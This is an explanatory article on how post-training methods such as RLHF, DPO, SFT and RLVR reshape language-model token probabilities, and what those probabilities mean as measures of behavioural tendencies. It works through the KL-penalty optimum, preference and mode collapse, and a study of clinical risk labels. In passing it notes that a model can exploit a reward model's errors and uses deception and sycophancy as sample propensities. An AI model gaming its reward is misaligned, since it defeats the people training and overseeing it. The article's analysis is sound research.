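# How RLHF and instruction tuning change token probabilities read as behavioural propensities

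## What does it mean to read a token probability as a propensity?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Chatbots use these probabilities to produce their answers one token at a time. Anyone with access to the model's weights can read the probabilities directly, so researchers often use them to measure behaviour. For example, if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after a question about whether it would deceive a user, a researcher might read this as a strong tendency to deceive.

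Developers rarely release the raw text predictor as an assistant, though. They first train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better, which changes its probabilities. Whether the new probabilities still measure a tendency depends on what the original ones measured, and people interpret a probability of 0.9 in at least three different ways.

### From scores to text

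For each token *i* in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit *z_i*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes each fixed context as having its own probability measure over the vocabulary. Here, "token probability" always means the probability of one particular next token after one given text.

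Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, or log-odds, measured in nats. A difference of 2.2 nats means odds of about 9 to 1, so if the two tokens share all the probability, they get about 0.9 and 0.1.

To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Before applying softmax, the program can divide all logits by a number called the temperature. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, temperatures above 1 flatten it, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. In greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token instead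 of drawing one at random.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A base model is trained only to predict text. Its developers adjust its weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a very large corpus. All training after that is called post-training, and it takes a few standard forms.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts the rankings, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it needs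 neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. Both methods include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human preferences with checks that a program can run, such as the unit tests, symbolic checkers and exact string matching listed in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026).

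A chat model, meaning a post-trained model that answers as an assistant, has usually gone through several of these stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on one openly documented family of models, describes applying RLVR to the best DPO checkpoints and releasing the result as the final Instruct model. For the next generation, Olmo 3, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the order for the Instruct version as instruction SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The "shared base" from which the Olmo 3 variants branch has already had a round of SFT on reasoning examples, so it is not a base model in the usual sense of a pure text predictor. The meaning of a comparison between "base" and "chat" probabilities therefore depends on which checkpoint "base" refers to.

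### What has to be fixed before a propensity has a value

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensities" for a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, such as stereotyping, sycophancy or norm-breaking choices. To turn that into a number one has to say a good deal more. A workable definition is the model's tendency to act in a certain way across a stated set of situations, under stated sampling settings. As a rate, it looks like this:

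propensity to do *a* = Σ_s w(s) · P(model does *a* | prompt built from *s*, sampling settings)

Here *s* runs over the situations and *w(s)* is the weight of each one in the mix.

Every symbol in that line hides a decision. The action *a* needs a rule that sorts outputs into those that count and those that do not. The weights matter because a rate is an average: a model that gives unsafe advice in 90% of medical conversations and 10% of legal ones has a propensity of 0.5 on an even mix and 0.74 on a mix that is four-fifths medical, with no change in the model at all. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make this complaint about current practice, where a single summary score depends on whichever situations the benchmark happened to include. (Their own remedy is to model a propensity as a hidden level on a scale, which is a different kind of quantity from a rate.)

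*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the prompt as a design rule that turns evidence into text. This is the right approach statistically, because the rule is part of the experiment. The instruction, field order, formatting, permitted answers and chat template all go into the context from which the network computes its logits. The sampling settings must also be specified, since how often the model gives an answer is undefined without them.

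### Three readings of 0.9

Suppose a chat model faces a multiple-choice question and gives the token "A" a probability of 0.9.

One reading of a 0.9 probability on "A" is about the text or the world. For a base model, it is a prediction that "A" would come next in about nine out of ten documents like this one. When the question has a right answer, people slide from that prediction to treating 0.9 as the chance that A is correct. Another reading is about the model's output, and means that the model will write "A" in 90% of runs if asked the same question many times. The strength reading also takes 0.9 as a sign of how firmly the model leans towards A, somewhat like a firm preference or a deep habit in a person. On that reading, a model at 0.99 has a stronger tendency than a model at 0.9, and we would expect its answer to change less under rewording, argument or pressure.

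Each reading has its own test, and a number could pass any one of them and fail the others. To check a 0.9 as confidence, one compares it with the share of correct answers across many questions on which the model gave 0.9. To check it as a frequency, one runs the model repeatedly and counts. To check it as the strength of a tendency, one needs an experiment that pushes against the tendency and records when the behaviour changes.

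### The one exact fact

Of the three readings, only the frequency reading comes with a guarantee. Let *p* be the probability of token A after a fixed context *c*. If we sample repeatedly from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, each run independently produces A with probability *p*. By the law of large numbers, the share of runs that produce A converges to *p* as the number of runs grows. The typical error after *n* runs is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about one percentage point for *p* = 0.9 and a thousand runs.

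A token's probability is how often the model will write that token when sampled, because the sampling program draws tokens according to those probabilities. This is true however the model was trained. If a base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and its chat version gives it 0.99, the base model will write A in 60% of runs and the chat model in 99%. The claim that post-training "distorts" the probabilities must therefore mean that they became a worse measure of something else, or that they no longer describe the base model.

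The companies behind closed models often do not expose token probabilities, but Wagner and Abend (2026) note in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers can often approximate them by sampling from the model. If the weights are open, a single pass through the network gives a probability that would otherwise take thousands of runs to estimate.

The guarantee covers only one token, after one exact text, with one sampling rule, and a reader who wants a propensity usually wants a measure that covers more.

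A token probability applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. A paraphrase of the question is a different context with its own logits, and no theorem links the two. Answers can also be paraphrased, so a model may split the probability of one answer over several strings, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Wagner and Abend describe the usual fix, which is to sum over all strings that refer to the same event, and point out that this quickly becomes difficult. For example, it is not clear which event a string like "probably heads" should count towards.

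Most actions also take many tokens. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so a ten-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a probability of about 0.6. A refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, and its first token may be "I", which also begins "I'd be happy to help". When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the frequency of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. The probability at the answer position after one chain of reasoning is only one term in that average.

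Sampling at a temperature other than 1 changes how often each token appears. If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the more likely one appears in about 98.8% of runs at temperature 0.5, in 75% at temperature 2, and in all of them under greedy decoding. Many deployed systems also cut off the unlikely tail of the distribution before sampling, which makes frequencies differ from the model's probabilities, most visibly for rare tokens.

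A token probability read as a propensity does not measure confidence or strength. A model that writes A in 90% of runs may be right every time it writes A, or never, and the 90% figure does not show how much pressure it would take to change the output.

### Estimating a distribution, predicting a response

In a position paper on the gap between frequency and confidence, Wagner and Abend give a reason to expect the gap to widen with post-training. They distinguish two tasks. In *distribution estimation*, a model learns to match the distribution that produced its data, ideally exactly. In *response prediction*, a model has to return a single output for each input, and the goal is to be wrong as rarely as possible.

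Estimating a coin's odds and predicting its flips require different probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, an estimator should give heads a probability of 0.7. A predictor who randomly calls heads in 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one who always calls heads is right 70% of the time. The best predictor therefore puts probability 1 on heads, and any move towards the coin's true odds lowers accuracy.

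Wagner and Abend say that pretraining is distribution estimation over text, while an instruction to answer a question calls for response prediction. In an example they take from earlier work on grammar, a model is given the bare words "The keys to the cabinet", and the probability of "are" should be close to how often it follows those words in text. If the prompt instead quotes the words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend therefore think the two distributions should differ, whereas the researchers who first compared the prompts expected a perfect model to give identical ones and treated the difference as a shortfall.

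Standard fine-tuning objectives can make a model concentrate probability on best guesses. SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so formally the model is still estimating a distribution, but it is now the distribution of helpful responses. If the people who wrote those responses gave their best guesses, the model learns to favour best guesses too. Reward-based training pushes in the same direction more directly, because the reward scores single outputs rather than the spread of outputs, and putting all probability on the best-scoring response maximises it. Only the penalty for distance from the reference model counteracts this.

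Chat models are known to give their answers more probability than their accuracy warrants. Much of the literature calls this a failure of calibration, meaning that the models' confidence doesn't match the share of answers that are correct. Wagner and Abend call this description "a category error", since the response distribution was never supposed to equal the probability of being correct. To get a probability for an event, they argue, one should ask the model to state it in its answer ("70% heads"), which they call second-order prediction. They concede that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too, but cite work that found them better calibrated than the token probabilities.

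The argument is convincing for an ideal predictor but explains real models less well. Wagner and Abend take overconfidence as evidence for their framework, but any process that sharpened the distribution for an unrelated reason would also produce overconfidence. Chat models also do not put all their probability on one answer, so their probabilities are neither clean estimates nor clean predictions. Reading probabilities as confidence was unreliable even without an instruction to predict. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal et al., 2026) tested models on completing texts where the correct probabilities were known. The models' predictions often differed from those probabilities, partly because earlier events that were independent of the outcome influenced them, and conventional multiple-choice tests did not catch the errors.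 Wagner and Abend expect something similar for base models, because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. They cite the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

The dispute concerns token probabilities as estimates of the world, so it is less of a problem for studying behaviour than it seems. If a chat model gives "heads" a probability of 0.99 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, that number is a bad estimate for the coin, but the model will still write "heads" in about 99 of 100 runs.

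### A worked case: HIGH or LOW

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) made such a measurement in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models (Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion) short descriptions of 768 patients from a public diabetes dataset, listing age, glucose, blood pressure and so on. They asked for exactly one word, HIGH or LOW, for each patient's risk of developing diabetes. They read the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, without having the models write anything.

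Since a model can begin its answer with "HIGH", "High" or "high", with or without a space in front, Liu and colleagues summed the probabilities of all single-token spellings of each word, giving q_H and q_L, and normalised:

P(HIGH | HIGH or LOW) = q_H / (q_H + q_L)

The normalisation has little effect here because the spellings of the two words together had at least 0.999 of the probability on average in every model, and never less than 0.98. If they had only 0.3, a normalised probability of 0.9 for HIGH would mean that the model writes HIGH in 27% of runs and neither word in 70%.

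Liu and colleagues call the result the model's "relative preference" between the two permitted responses, which suggests a measure of how strongly the model prefers one. Strictly, it is the share of runs that would give HIGH if we sampled the first token at temperature 1 after this exact prompt and discarded the few runs that gave neither word. Even incidental details of the prompt have to match, and the example that Liu and colleagues print opens with a knowledge cutoff and a line giving today's date as 26 July 2024. A result of 90% also doesn't mean a 90% risk of diabetes, since the prompt asks for a classification and a cautious doctor may well classify a 30% risk as high.

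The study then used greedy decoding, choosing HIGH whenever q_H exceeded q_L, which gives a different kind of propensity, a rate over patients. When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models labelled between 51% (the smaller Llama) and 72% (the smaller Qwen) of the patients without diabetes as HIGH. Sampling could give different rates. If a model gave HIGH a probability of 0.55 for every patient in a hypothetical group, the greedy rule would label all of them HIGH, while sampling at temperature 1 would label about 55% of them HIGH.

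Small changes in wording shifted the log-odds between HIGH and LOW. Adding a sentence that missed cases and false alarms cost the same shifted every model towards LOW, by a median of 1.125 nats in the largest one, which is enough to lower a patient's probability of HIGH from 0.9 to about 0.75. Liu and colleagues also varied the stated costs. A missed case that is twenty times as costly as a false alarm should push the log-odds further towards HIGH than one that is twice as costly, and raising the relative cost of false alarms should push them towards LOW. They tested four models with three phrasings of the cost sentence, and only the two larger models under the original phrasing shifted correctly in both directions. Anyone who had tested only that phrasing on those models would have concluded that they generally weigh costs correctly, but both failed under each of the two paraphrases, which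 kept the meaning the same.

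## Why does preference training change the probabilities?

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B, and in ordinary text people write A 60% of the time and B 40%. Let *q* be the probability that a model gives to A. Pretraining adjusts *q* to lower the cross-entropy loss, which on average is

−0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.6, so a model trained well on enough text ends up with probabilities that match the frequencies in the text.

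Preference training scores the replies instead. If A earns a reward of r_A and B earns r_B, the average reward is

q · r_A + (1 − q) · r_B

This is a straight line, so unless it is flat, its highest point is at one end. If r_A is larger by any amount, the best value of *q* is 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that 51% of raters prefer. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give that reply.

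Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, because the optimum would still be a model that writes only the top-scoring text, or the texts that tie for the top. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and code in which training for reward made the samples less fluent and less varied.

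### The penalty and the optimum it produces

To prevent this, developers subtract the penalty for distance from the reference model, which is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole reply *y* after a fixed prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same reply. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

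J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is a number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out for any reward with an upper limit. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

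J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the one best model. Dymetman calls it the tilted distribution, because it is the reference distribution with probability shifted towards high-reward outputs.

For any two replies, Z cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

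Training therefore adds (r_A − r_B)/β nats to the reference model's log-odds of A over B. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.22 turns even odds into about 9 to 1.

The formula applies to whole replies, so the probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin with it. This sum is proportional to the token's old probability times the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that the reference model would write after it. When β is small, that average depends mostly on the replies with the highest rewards. Suppose the reference model gives two opening tokens a probability of 0.5 each. The first always leads to a reply with a reward of 0.5. The second leads to a reward of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is only 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimal model still opens with the second token 94% of the time, because the probabilities of later tokens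 have also shifted and it now almost always continues with the good reply. A rise in the probability of an opening word is therefore weak evidence about how raters judged the replies that used to follow it.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. On this view, RLHF updates a distribution over texts on the assumption that the text is good, as measured by the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the penalty as controlling the size of the update. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, and a very weak one amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

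The reading works best for rules that a text either keeps or breaks. Suppose the rule is that the model must never swear. The posterior is then the reference model's distribution with every text that contains swearing removed, and the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. Sampling from the reference model and discarding the samples that contain swearing would produce the same distribution without any training. A token probability of 0.9 in such a model means that 90% of the reference model's swearing-free continuations from that point start with that token.

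A graded reward gives no such plain meaning. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard way to turn it into evidence, but add that there are others. The strength of the evidence also depends on β, so two teams with the same reference model and the same ratings could choose different values of β and get different "posteriors". Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings and does not yet explain why, in RLHF experiments, the expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

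### Two replies and a nearly even vote

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the optimum in terms of how raters vote. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer A to B is

p = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The reward difference is then the log-odds of the vote, ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting that into the ratio above gives

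π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

or, in the form that Slocum and colleagues use, π ∝ π_ref · p^(1/β). The exponent matters a great deal because developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the vote is raised to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

In the example from the start of this section, the reference model gives reply A a probability of 0.6 and reply B 0.4. If 55% of raters prefer A, the raters' odds in favour of A are 1.22 to 1. At β = 0.1, raising these odds to the 10th power gives about 7.4 to 1. Multiplying by the reference odds of 1.5 gives 11.2 to 1, so the optimal model gives A a probability of 0.92 and B 0.08. At β = 0.01, it produces B about once in 780 million replies.

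The table shows the optimal probability of A for this reference model under three different votes.

| | 55% of raters prefer A | Raters split evenly | 45% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.01 | above 0.999999 | 0.60 | below 0.000001 |

The 0.92 combines the frequency of A in text (0.6) with the share of raters who like it (0.55), in proportions set by β. It is a poor measure of how strongly anyone prefers A, since a nearly tied vote can produce a probability of 0.999999. If one rater in ten switched away from A, the probability at β = 0.1 would fall from 0.92 to 0.17, and at β = 0.01 the model would go from almost always writing A to almost never writing it.

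Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. Their main point is that the bias remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They attribute it to the KL penalty, which carries the reference model's leanings into the trained model. Earlier explanations had blamed poor reward models, overfitting, or combining many people's preferences into one score. The top row of the table shows a small example of the bias, where a 55% vote becomes a probability of 0.65 even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove the bias.

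### Small differences and exact ties

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) infer from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, their example of weak regularisation, a reward gap of 0.01 adds 10 nats to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so in effect only one solution is left. They conclude that a perfectly working training algorithm would still produce a collapsed model, because that is what the objective specifies.

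The other consequence is that if two outputs earn exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, because the exponential factor is 1. Such ties occur constantly in RLVR, where a program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. If the reference model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, the optimal model will too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, since the rarer solution remains rarer. It differs from the first sort of collapse because the concentration was already in the reference model and training did not remove it.

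The rule about ties also limits a claim by Slocum and colleagues. They say that when a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model would still choose one of them nearly all the time. By their own formula, this requires at least a slight preference. With an exactly even vote, the synonyms keep their old ratio, as in the middle column of the table. The model would write the preferred synonym more than 99.9% of the time if the vote were 52 to 48, with even reference odds and β = 0.01.

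### Raters like familiar text

Exact ties are probably rare when the rewards come from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a general liking for text that is familiar and easy to predict. They base this on findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like what they have often seen. Since a base model gives high probability to typical text, they use its log-probability as a measure of typicality and write the reward as

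r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is how useful the reply really is and α is the size of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful replies, training shifts probability towards those that were already most likely under the reference model, because it raises the reference probabilities to a power γ above 1. If γ were 3, two equally useful replies with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up at about 0.77 and 0.23.

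To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted value of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07.

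This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much sharpening follows. The fit in *Verbalized Sampling* used log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole reply, so we can't simply put 0.57 and a β of 0.1 into the formula, which would give a γ of 6.7. If the per-token figure is an average, then in a reply of 100 tokens the bias per nat is a hundred times smaller and γ is about 1.06. Even that can matter, because two long replies can easily differ by 20 nats, and the extra 0.06 would then roughly triple the odds between them. Matching on correctness also doesn't rule out other differences between replies. Predictable text may be clearer, in which case some of the apparent bias is a reasonable judgement of quality.

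### Why SFT and DPO also narrow the output

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, and it narrows a model's outputs when its examples are less varied than the pretraining text. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, split a response into its meaning (what a story is about, say) and its wording. Developers want instruction tuning to change how the model responds to a request, but under this loss the model also learns which meanings occur in the examples, and instruction data covers far fewer meanings than the web does. If this causes the narrowing, training on more examples should make the output less varied, because the model would fit the narrow data more closely. Springer and colleagues found that it did, and also that models which gave higher likelihood to held-out fine-tuning data wrote less varied stories.

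The same mechanism can widen a distribution. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured diversity by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. They fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models initially had too little variety, and their answers coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human ones in the median case. After enough fine-tuning, all four came close to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between a model's coincidence rate and that of its target can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them, so a model that fits its data closely must also have about the right variety. Diversity rose with more data in this study but fell in Springer and colleagues' work. The two results are consistent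 because SFT moves a model towards the spread of its examples, and the usual examples are single good answers in a fairly uniform style.

DPO leads to the same optimum as RLHF. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l* it minimises

−ln σ( β · ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The quantity β · ln(π/π_ref) stands in for the reward. A 55% vote corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2, so at β = 0.1 the model has to move the log-odds between the two replies by 2 nats to represent it. This is the same factor of 7.4 as before. In practice a dataset often contains only one judgement for each pair, and then the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the replies grows. Nothing in that single record shows that the next rater might have disagreed.

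### How actual training departs from the optimum

The numbers above describe an ideal model and are not predictions for any particular chatbot. Training starts at the reference model and usually ends before it reaches the optimum. Stopping early often matters more than the KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between the reference distribution and the tilted one. Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because the training target is still biased. The reward model also only approximates what people want, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model trained against it can exploit its errors.

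A network may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution, and Dymetman argues that this is how RLVR produces collapse. In theory, a reward of 0 or 1 should not cause collapse, because the tilted distribution approaches what he calls the filtered model as β shrinks. The filtered model is the base model with wrong answers removed and the ratios among correct ones unchanged. In his toy example, the base model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Without a penalty, however, any model that always answers correctly gets a perfect score, even if it always gives the same answer.

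The problem arises when training has to select between imperfect models. Dymetman compares two candidates in the toy example. One is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost exactly as the filtered model does. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. If β is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective, because the five-point gain in correctness outweighs its larger divergence from the base model. Calculating from his numbers puts the threshold at a β of about 0.064, which is within the usual range for preference training. Some recent RLVR recipes drop the divergence penalty altogether. The argument is mathematical and the example has only five outputs, so it shows that collapse can happen this way, but measurements are needed to find out how often it does in large models.

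The formula also doesn't explain why chat models become very concentrated on prompts where no rater could have had much of a preference, since it allows large changes only where rewards differ. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports gaps of more than 14 nats between options that the model was asked to choose with equal probability. Starting from even odds at β = 0.1, a 14-nat gap would require about 80% of raters to favour one option. It seems more likely that the model has learned from other prompts to put most of its probability on one answer, and does the same on these. In one simple version of this idea, post-training scales up all the logits.

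### Is this a fault?

There are good reasons for an assistant to concentrate its probability. Suppose users ask whether a claim is true, and the model's evidence makes it 80% likely. If the model sampled its answer from that belief, it would say yes to about four users in five and no to the rest. A better assistant would say "probably" to all of them, putting its uncertainty into words as Wagner and Abend recommend. The token "probably" would then have a probability close to 1. Most people also wanted concentrated answers from base models, and usually ran them at a low temperature to keep the output sensible.

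That defence depends on the model being good enough to say "probably". A weaker one may learn to say yes every time, and then the 80% appears neither in the words nor in the probabilities. The defence also covers only requests that have a best reply. People who want ideas for a story often ask for several and pick one, and some methods for hard problems take a vote over many attempts. Both need variety, which a reward that scores one reply at a time can't encourage. A rater who sees one name for a character may be satisfied with it, even if the model would give the same name to a thousand other people.

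Others see the concentration as a loss of information. Korbak and colleagues accept that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one, but they still want the full distribution because people can use it to measure the model's uncertainty and to combine several samples into a better answer. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that uses a model to decide whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on the majority option can't show the split. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point using a multiple-choice question on reducing income inequality. If a survey found 55% support for the most popular policy, a model that gives it a probability of 99% misrepresents public opinion.

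The last example is less convincing than the others. A model that matched the survey would recommend the most popular policy in 55% of conversations and something else in the rest, so each user would still see only one view. A reply that listed the policies with their levels of support would serve every user better, and its tokens could have probabilities near 1. Users need the information to reach them in some form, but researchers who read probabilities directly are affected when the probabilities no longer contain it.

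### Changing the objective

Several groups have proposed objectives with a less concentrated optimum. Slocum and colleagues start by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One part rewards entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the model's own distribution is. The other rewards replies that the reference model finds likely. Standard training gives both parts the same weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy part its own weight α, and the optimum becomes

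π ∝ π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

In the two-reply example with β = 0.1, the standard setting (α = 0.1) gave A a probability of 0.92. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 0.77, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 0.56, close to the raters' 55%. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term, so that the optimum matches the raters' split exactly. Because pure entropy would also reward gibberish, their practical version applies only to responses that resemble natural language. In their experiments with two older models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, it reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 41% and 29% respectively.

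MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), from GX-Chen and colleagues, keeps the penalty and changes the rewards. It uses the ratio formula to calculate how much extra reward would make a good but rare output as probable as a good and common one. If the reference model writes two correct proofs in a ratio of 9 to 1, the rarer proof gets a bonus of 0.1 · ln 9, or about 0.22, at β = 0.1. The optimal model then spreads its probability evenly over all the good outputs and stays close to the reference model where there are none. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability that the model currently gives to the outcome. Frequent outcomes then receive less reward each time, and the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. Unlike an ordinary reward, these scores depend on the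 model's whole distribution, so they can favour a mixture of outcomes.

These methods make the probabilities easier to interpret by changing what the model does. In the two-reply example, a model trained with α = 1 gives reply B to 44% of users instead of 8%. This is good if B is another good story, but not if it is worse advice that 45% of raters happened to like. Slocum and colleagues point out that some disagreement between raters is random error, which favouring the majority cancels out. They got the best results from settings between the standard one and α = 1. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference data and tested it on mathematics, standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems, and the more varied models did better only on hard problems with many attempts. A developer who adopted such an objective to make the probabilities easier to interpret would release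 a model with different propensities, and a researcher would learn from its probabilities about that model, not the one that standard training would have produced.

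## How much narrower are chat models' outputs, and which training stage narrows them?

There are several theoretical reasons to expect post-training to concentrate a model's outputs, but we can't infer from them how concentrated a released model is or which stage contributed most. The first well-known report of the effect attributed it to the wrong stage.

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as Janus, compared the OpenAI base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When Janus asked the tuned model "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, it gave nearly the same evasive answer every time, and many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. For a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When Janus changed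 words in the middle of an answer and let the tuned model continue, the text usually drifted back to the same ending, sometimes word for word. Janus called these endings attractors and found none in the base model.

The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* to correct this. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the same kind of prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 disappeared, and across four prompts the base model's distribution was not consistently wider than the tuned models'.

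That evidence was thin because it came from a few prompts and one token after each. One commenter objected that poems from text-davinci-003 were much more alike than poems from text-davinci-002, and that next-token entropy would miss this. A model can have many options at every word and still produce similar texts. The commenter gave the example of an OpenAI model over-trained to produce positive text, which ended its stories with a wedding party whatever the prompt.

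### Marbles in a bag

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) measured the effect on many more prompts by reading the probabilities directly. A typical prompt describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and stops just before the colour of the drawn marble. The correct probability for "red" is about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

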